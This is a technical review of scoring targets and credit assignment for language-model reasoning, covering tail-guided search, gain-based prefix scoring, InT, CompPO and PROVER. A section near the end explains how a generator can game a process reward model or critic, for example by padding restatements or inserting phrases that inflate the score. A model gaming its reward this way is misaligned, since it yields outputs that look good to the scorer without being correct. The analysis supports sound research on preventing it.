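Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, estimate the expected best of N completions directly. Their method samples several openings of 100 tokens, completes each one m times and scores the results with an ordinary reward model. For each opening it takes the top 10% of the rewards, fits the upper end of a normal distribution to them, and predicts

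expected best of N = μ + σ·E(N),

where μ and σ are the fitted mean and spread, and E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The rest of the budget goes to the opening with the highest prediction. With N = 500, E(N) is about 3.0, so an opening with mean 0 and spread 1 beats one with mean 0.5 and spread 0.7, by 3.0 to 2.6.

In one test, they changed only the selection rule, from the predicted best reward to the average reward. Llama-3.2-1B wrote solutions to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with a budget of 500 completions per problem. The rewards of the chosen solutions summed to 91.2 with the predicted best and 61.5 with the average, a difference of about one point per problem.

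This is the most direct evidence that the target matters, but results are measured by the score from the same reward model used for selection, not by the number of right answers. AIME answers are either right or wrong, so the two rules would rank openings identically if the scores tracked correctness perfectly. Some of the extra reward may come from solutions that the reward model overrates, since selecting for extreme scores also favors those solutions. The estimates are also rough because, by the paper's formula, a budget of 500 allows about 48 completions for each of five openings, so each fit uses about five rewards.

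The paper's theory doesn't settle whether to predict the average or the best result either. Li and colleagues prove that their search can beat best-of-N sampling even when best-of-N has a much larger budget, but they use an example in which every opening has the same spread of results. Ranking the openings by average or by predicted best therefore gives the same order, and the advantage comes from concentrating samples on a good opening.

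The best result is the natural target when only one success is needed. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a single open problem, such as finding a faster program for a graphics processor. Their search revises complete candidate solutions instead of extending prefixes, but they still have to choose between the average and the best result when scoring a candidate. They use the highest reward among the solutions made directly from it, whereas earlier methods used the mean. They also add a bonus for candidates the search has rarely tried.

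The training objective is a soft value that approaches the maximum reward as the weight on high rewards grows. Too much weight early on made training unstable, and too little later made the training signal vanish, so the method adjusts the weight for each starting candidate. On one processor, the final program ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The method differs from its rivals in several ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of training towards the maximum.

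### What the soft value assumes about later choices

The average is the expected result if the unguided generator finishes the text, while the maximum assumes that every later choice is perfect. The soft value lies between these. It is the exact score for a decoder that guides the generator to the end and is penalized, with strength β, for straying from the unguided generator.

Suppose the generator is equally likely to write A or B, and β = 0.2. The weights, exp(soft value/β), are 17.3 for A and 12.2 for B, so the guided generator writes A 59% of the time. After A, the same guidance raises the chance of the good continuation from 10% to 86%, for an expected reward of 0.89. Subtracting the penalty of 0.32 for departing from the generator's original probabilities leaves 0.57, A's soft value. A is worth choosing because the later choices will also be guided. If guidance stopped after A, the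 expected reward would be 0.28.

In practice, a small β is appropriate only if the decoder will select strongly for rare continuations and the scores are good enough for it to find them.

### Gain: comparing a prefix with a fresh start

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, propose that a prefix's score should measure how much the prefix helps. For a problem x, a prefix p and a "student" model s that finishes the solution, they define the gain as

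g(x, p) = q(x, p) − q(x, ∅),

where q(x, p) is the student's chance of success when it continues from the prefix, and q(x, ∅) is its chance when it starts from scratch. A negative gain means the student would do better to start again. If the average reward from the prompt alone were 0.3, the gains in the two-prefix example would be −0.02 for A and +0.20 for B.

Zhou and colleagues use six small models as students, each generating eight completions per prefix. They rescale each student's gains to a common range, average them across students, and compare pairs of prefixes from the same problem. Each pair contains either two prefixes of one solution or prefixes of similar length from two solutions. They then train a 4-billion-parameter model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

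Subtracting the success rate from scratch has no effect on these comparisons. For two prefixes of one problem,

g(x, p₁) − g(x, p₂) = q(x, p₁) − q(x, p₂),

because q(x, ∅) appears in both gains. The rescaling only divides this difference by a constant for each student. The model therefore learns to rank prefixes by the students' average success, which is a value. The subtraction could still help a program decide when to abandon a prefix, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix a zero point. The program would also need a score for the empty prefix, from a model trained to compare it with the others.

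In the beam search tests, each stage generates N candidate continuations, split equally among the prefixes in the beam. A continuation adds at most 256 tokens and ends at a natural boundary such as a full stop or a new line. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for four scoring models built on the same 4-billion-parameter base.

| Scoring model | Qwen2.5-3B, N = 4 | Qwen2.5-3B, N = 100 | Llama-3.1-8B, N = 4 | Llama-3.1-8B, N = 100 |
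|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels (PRM) | 66.4% | 69.2% | 43.2% | 23.0% |
| Values (PQM) | 65.6% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 53.0% |
| Steps linked to outcomes (CRM) | 67.6% | 74.6% | 50.2% | 65.6% |
| Gain (PUM) | 71.8% | 78.0% | 57.4% | 73.6% |

The gain-trained model also led at the two intermediate budgets and on a second benchmark. These large differences show that it is a strong scorer for search, but they are much weaker evidence about the choice of target. The value model learned from the same pool of prefixes, and gain and value agree within a problem, so its worse results must come from some other part of the training, perhaps the loss or the way the labels combine the students. The PRM doesn't represent soundness well either, because it learned from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels.

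How well a score works also depends on which models' continuations it predicts. Zhou and colleagues trained one version with more weight on the weak students and another with more weight on the strong ones. The version that favored weak students worked better for Llama-3.1-8B, while the other worked better for the more capable Qwen2.5-32B. Students of similar ability also agreed more about individual prefixes. An average over several models is thus a reasonable default for a scorer meant to serve many generators, but a score for one generator should come from models of similar ability.

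### Matching the target to the use

The right target depends on what the program will do after it has the score.

| Use | Suitable target |
|---|---|
| Sample one completion and return it | Average final reward |
| Sample n completions and keep the best | Expected best of n |
| Add to completions already collected | Expected improvement on the best so far |
| Guide every later token, with a penalty for straying | Soft value with the same β |
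| Decide whether to start again | Gain over a fresh start, for the same number of completions |
| Show a reader where the reasoning went wrong | Soundness |

The best reachable reward suits a search thorough enough to find the best continuation, which few are.

Developers usually train a generator to raise its average reward, so the natural target for prediction is the average under the current generator. If they plan to sample many responses and keep one, they could train for the best of n instead, but a user who samples only one response may then get a worse answer.

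Even a target that suits the intended use may be too hard to learn. If ten completions are sampled from prefix A, there is a 35% chance that none reaches the good ending. The sample's average and maximum are then both 0.2, which is 0.08 below the true average but 0.8 below the best reachable reward. With few completions per prefix, a search that keeps the best of n might do better with a well-estimated average than with a badly estimated maximum.

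An experiment could test this by varying only the target. One generator would write four openings for each of 1,000 programming tasks and complete each opening 64 times. The reward would be the share of hidden tests a completion passes. Each opening's 64 rewards would be used to compute all of its labels: the average, the soft value at two settings of β, the expected best of 8 and the highest reward seen. A separate network would learn each label, with network size, openings and loss held constant and the labels rescaled to the same spread. Each network would then choose openings for new tasks under three conditions: the system returns one completion, keeps the best of eight, or continues to use the network to guide the generator to the end. The hidden tests, not a reward model, would measure the results. A second set of tasks with right-or-wrong rewards would serve as a control.

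If the choice of target matters in practice, the network trained on averages should score higher when the program returns one completion, and the network trained on the best of eight should score higher when the program keeps the best of eight. They should perform about equally on the control tasks. If the network trained on averages scores highest under all three conditions, the other targets are too noisy to learn from 64 completions, and a developer with that budget should predict the average whatever the search does next.

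## Where credit assignment still fails

A score that works well for search can still be a poor guide for training. Training requires a score that identifies the steps that changed the result, and researchers disagree about whether any score computed partway through a response does this well enough to help. VinePPO and the generative critic suggest that more accurate value estimates improve training, but neither shows that the improvement comes from crediting the right steps.

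### Small differences drown in noise

Suppose one prefix leads to success 50% of the time and another 55%. A developer samples K completions from each and compares the success rates. Each rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/K, which is about 0.25/K here, and the variances of independent samples add. The difference between the two rates therefore has a standard error of

√(0.25/K + 0.25/K) = √(0.5/K).

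For a difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors,

2 · √(0.5/K) = 0.05, so K = 0.5/0.025² = 800.

A single comparison takes 1,600 completions. Even then, the estimated difference reaches two standard errors only about half the time, because it falls below the true difference as often as above it. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 1,570 completions from each prefix. Success rates near 0 or 1 require fewer completions. For rates of 0.05 and 0.10, reaching two standard errors takes about 220 from each prefix.

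Training methods use far fewer completions. With eight per prefix, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.25, five times the difference itself. The better prefix then scores lower about a third of the time, and the two tie about a fifth of the time.

Training can still work with estimates this rough because the policy gradient averages over many responses, so unbiased errors largely cancel, as they do in VinePPO. The errors don't cancel when a method acts only on the most favourable estimates, or when it has to identify which step in a single response was responsible for the outcome.

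Restarting a response from its text adds some extra noise to sampled values. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) compares this with resuming from the internal state saved during generation. Resuming from the saved state reproduced the next token's log-probability exactly in 61% to 94% of tests, depending on the set-up, while sending the text back did so in only 2.6% to 5.7%. Even the smallest rounding difference prevents an exact match, so these figures measure how often the log-probabilities differ, not by how much.

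A learned critic needs fewer completions because it pools evidence from similar prefixes, but it adds errors. The generative critic's typical error is 0.23, more than four times the 0.05 difference in the example. Errors on neighbouring prefixes may partly cancel, but such a critic is still unlikely to detect effects that small reliably. The alternative is to run many completions for a few decisions and give the rest equal credit.

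### Sound steps in failed responses

Equal credit is right on average because a sound opening also appears in responses that succeed. On hard problems, there may be no successful responses. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report that more than 80% of the groups of responses to their olympiad-level problems contained no success at the start of training. The generator learns nothing from such groups under GRPO, even though much of a failed response can be sound. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the first error in failed solutions, and more than 60% of these errors came after the fiftieth step.

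Their method, intervention training or InT, corrects the first error instead of scoring every step:

1. The generator attempts a problem and fails.
2. The same generator compares its attempt with a reference solution, step by step, and picks out the first wrong step.
3. It writes one replacement for that step. The program discards replacements that contain the final answer.
4. The program samples 32 continuations from the sound opening plus the replacement, and keeps the correction if at least one succeeds.
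5. Fine-tuning teaches the generator the opening and the replacement, but not the continuation. Ordinary GRPO follows.

The method relies on the generator being better at comparing its work with a known solution than at finding one. To test this, Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each, and had the model continue from different points.

| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
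|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| The opening before the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| The opening and the original wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| The opening and a correction written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
| The opening and a correction written with it | 1.56% | 80 |
| The opening and a correction by a 30-billion-parameter model | 2.87% | 101 |

The paper gives 32 continuations per problem. With that many, solving 29 of 334 problems would mean a success rate of at least 0.27%, which is higher than the reported rate, so the rates probably come from more samples. This discrepancy is too small to explain the increase to 1.56%.

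The second and third rows show why a value function would miss these errors. Writing the wrong step lowers the chance of success from 0.073% to 0.071%, so its advantage is practically zero. The generator almost always fails from that opening, and this error is no worse than what it usually writes there. But the chance of success is about 1.5 percentage points lower after the wrong step than after the corrected one. As in Zhang's definition of credit, the credit a step receives depends on the reference action, and InT uses a better step as the reference instead of the generator's average choice. This requires a source of better steps, and the generator was only weakly able to supply them without the reference solution.

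The next table gives accuracy after training. Accuracy on the first two tests is based on single attempts. On the last two, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. The averages are over all four tests.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| GRPO | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
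| Reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| Solutions rewritten in full, then GRPO | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% | 28.7% |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% |

The InT paper's abstract reports a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but GRPO alone provides almost 12 of them, and the test has 40 hand-picked problems. Across the four tests, InT adds about 3 points to GRPO. The paper's average lead is 5.5 points because it also includes the training problems.

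InT also benefits from reference solutions, which plain GRPO doesn't use. The two other methods that learned from reference solutions did worse than GRPO, so the way InT uses them seems to matter. Fine-tuning on the successful continuation as well was harmful in a separate test on 235 problems, where the generator solved 202 at least once when it learned only the opening and the correction, but 111 when it also learned the continuation. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying a full solution narrows what the generator tries later. They did not compare InT with a process reward model, so it is unclear whether correcting steps works better than scoring them.

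InT does not address faulty steps in successful responses, such as the false 17 × 4 = 64 in a solution that still answers 408. GRPO makes that line more likely along with the rest of the solution, and even perfect credit assignment based on the final answer would not penalize it unless it lowered the chance of success. Training for sound reasoning requires rewarding it directly, through a judge or a process reward model, but the generator can then learn to exploit that score.

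### Choices that matter together

Suppose a proof needs an early lemma and a later trick that uses it. The generator states the lemma half the time and finds the trick one time in ten, and it succeeds only with both. Its chance of success is 0.05 at the start, 0.10 after the lemma and 1 after the trick. Each step's advantage is the change in that chance, so the lemma gets +0.05 and the trick +0.90, although the proof needs both. If the proof could present the trick first, the trick would get +0.45 and the lemma +0.50.

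These advantages are correct for a small training update. Stating the lemma more often helps little while the generator rarely finds the trick, and the lemma's advantage grows as the trick becomes more common. But the lemma's advantage of +0.05 is hard to detect, and if omitting the lemma makes proofs shorter, the generator may stop stating it before learning the trick. The advantages also misrepresent why a particular proof succeeded.

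SCAR uses Shapley values, which average the two orders and give the lemma about 0.28 and the trick about 0.68, wherever each appears in the proof. Zhang points out that calculating these values exactly requires evaluating every subset of the segments, over a million for 20 segments, so SCAR samples instead. Some subsets also make little sense as text, since a trick that cites the lemma is meaningless without it.

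Delayed effects make credit assignment fail when the value function is poorly estimated. A perfect value function changes as soon as the generator makes a decision that affects the outcome, however late the consequences appear, but a learned critic's prediction may not change until later. Suppose a sign error on line 3 stays hidden until the generator checks its work on line 40, and the critic's prediction falls only then. A method that assigns credit by changes in the prediction will penalise the check, which was correct and useful, instead of the error.

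### Letting credit follow attention

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) proposes using the generator's internal workings to decide how far back credit should reach. PPO usually passes later changes in predicted value back to earlier tokens, with weights that shrink by the same factor at every token. The paper argues that this factor should depend on how the generator used the earlier text.

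Their method, CompPO, uses the generator's attention weights. If a_ti is the weight on token i at position t, the concentration is

H_t = Σ a_ti², summed over the earlier tokens i.

H_t is 1 when all the weight is on one token, and 1/n when it is spread evenly over n tokens. CompPO adjusts this for the length of the text and converts it into a gate κ_t, which is higher when attention is more concentrated. A change in predicted value at token u then counts towards the credit for an earlier token t with weight

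λ^(u−t) · κ_t · κ_(t+1) · … · κ_(u−1).

The gate also scales down the next prediction when CompPO computes the critic's training target. The critic is a small add-on that reuses the generator's internal states and attention weights.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, with five runs of each main version, and tested it on 500 held-out problems.

| Method | Final accuracy |
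|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.8% |
| Fixed gate, ordinary critic | 52.6% |
| Attention gate, ordinary critic | 55.2% |
| Fixed gate, new critic | 56.4% |
| Gates shuffled among tokens, new critic | 58.7% |
| Gate set by position alone, new critic | 59.7% |
| Full CompPO | 61.4% |

Every CompPO run beat every GRPO run, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But much of it does not depend on the attention in a particular response, since a gate that uses only a token's position comes within 1.7 points of the full method. Increasing GRPO's batch from 16 to 64 responses per update also narrowed the gap. With the larger batch, GRPO averaged 60.2% across seven other benchmarks, against 61.7% for CompPO, though this comparison used one run of each.

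The reported gates make it doubtful that CompPO solves the problem of delayed effects. They average 0.61 and λ is 0.95, so a typical weight shrinks by about 42% per token and is below half a percent after ten tokens. Even at the highest gate the formula allows, about 0.80, the weight falls below 0.01% after 35 tokens, while responses can run to 16,000. The critic's targets shrink similarly, so a perfect critic would predict values near zero until close to the end. Shi and colleagues say they don't claim to carry the final reward undiminished through a long response. The fixed-gate versions carry reward over equally short distances, so comparing CompPO with them is a weaker test than comparing it with undiscounted PPO would have been.

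Some part of the method improves training, but the evidence that it credits the right tokens is weak. Shi and colleagues test the critic against its own training targets instead of fresh completions, and they leave unclear whether the critic's loss also changes the generator's weights. They report no training times, and all their experiments use mathematics and models of at most 8 billion parameters. They describe attention as a useful signal, not a causal explanation.

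### When the generator optimises the score

Rewarding the generator for each step gives it something new to exploit. Suppose a process reward model gives every harmless step 0.9, and a correct answer adds 1. A correct three-step solution then gets 3.7, while ten restatements of the question get 9 with no answer. Zhang describes PURE, a 2025 method designed to prevent this. It values a state by the lowest step reward still to come, instead of the sum of those rewards, so padding adds nothing. But a response with one harmless step and no answer would still score 0.9, so the final result has to count as well.

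Published accuracy curves rarely separate exploitation from other failures. Shi and colleagues ran PPO with a learned critic twice in each of six settings, starting from a generator with 42.4% accuracy. Average accuracy peaked at 47.7% and ended at 34.4%. In one setting with a high learning rate, it fell from 49.8% to 22.6%. The generator could have learned to produce text that the critic overrates, but an unstable critic could also have misdirected the updates without such exploitation. Tracking the critic's predictions could distinguish the two, because under exploitation they should rise while real success falls. The ARGS results with Mistral-7B had a similar pattern during decoding, where the steering model's score rose and a second reward model's score fell.

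A critic's errors are much harder for the generator to exploit when the critic is used only as a baseline. Suppose the phrase "let me double-check" raises the critic's prediction from 0.4 to 0.7, while the true chance of success stays at 0.4. If credit is the change in the prediction, the phrase gets +0.3 every time, and the generator learns to write it everywhere. If credit is instead the final reward minus the prediction before the phrase, the phrase gets 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 on average. The inflated 0.7 affects only later tokens, and it lowers the credit for every alternative equally. This is why TCRM could serve as PPO's critic without measurable harm to the text.

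With this protection, the score no longer identifies the step that mattered. Rewards based on changes in the score do identify steps, but they also reward the generator for finding the score's mistakes. Values estimated from fresh completions avoid this conflict because they depend on actual results, although the generator could still exploit a faulty answer checker.

### Actions that cannot be replayed

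Sampling a fresh completion requires returning to the earlier state. An agent that has sent an email or changed a shared database may be unable to do so. Its logs can also be insufficient for comparing actions, which Zhang proves with a case like the following. An agent uses tool A on half its runs and tool B on the others, depending on a server setting that the logs omit, and every run succeeds. Tool A might have worked on all the runs and tool B only on the runs where it was used, or the reverse. The logs would be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from them which tool was better.

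Where a program can restore the earlier state, the main obstacle is the amount of computation that fresh runs require. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes PROVER, a method that uses fresh runs only for selected decisions. It works on groups of eight attempts in which one to three succeeded. A language model compares a successful attempt with the failures and proposes up to four consecutive actions that may have made the difference. The program restores the states before and after those actions and runs the agent eight times from each. If the success rate is higher from the later state, the program adds the difference between the two rates to the GRPO credit for those actions.

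With a 4-billion-parameter agent, PROVER averaged 64.4% success across a simulated household, a simulated shop and a document search task, compared with 60.1% for GRPO. GRPO averaged 59.8% when given the same number of extra runs. When the actions to check were chosen at random instead of by the language model, average success was 59.7%, so the selection matters as much as the checking. PROVER generated only 2% to 17% more text than GRPO. The reported spread comes from repeated evaluations, so it may understate the variation between training runs.

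Eight runs per state is still very few, and PROVER discards negative estimates, so at a success rate of one half, actions with no effect would get an average bonus of about 0.10 from noise alone. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias and also note that the method doesn't distinguish between the actions within a selected group. For real purchases or emails, a developer would have to train in a copy of the system or rely on a model's guess about what would have happened.

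### Measuring credit and performance together

To show whether more accurate credit improves training, an experiment has to measure both the accuracy of the credit and the benefit to training. The VinePPO and generative critic studies measured both. PROVER's comparison with GRPO gives both methods the same number of agent runs but doesn't check the credit against larger samples.

One could take 300 decisions from a small generator's responses, half from successes and half from failures, and sample 800 completions before and after each decision, for a total of 480,000. Every method would then assign credit to the same decisions. When a decision's measured effect exceeds two standard errors, the method's credit should have the same sign and roughly the same size. Random decisions would include few pairs of choices that work only together, or early choices whose effects appear much later, so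 some tasks should be designed to contain a known case of one or the other.

Each method would then train the same generator with the same total computing time, including time for labels, judges, critics and restored states. For GRPO, that time would go to larger groups. Methods that use reference solutions would need a separate comparison in which every method has them. Each method would need at least five training runs, and its credit would be checked again halfway through training because the generator will have changed.

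Finer credit is worth the extra effort if methods that assign credit more accurately also produce better generators. If accuracy and final performance are unrelated, the gains so far probably come from less noise or extra information.
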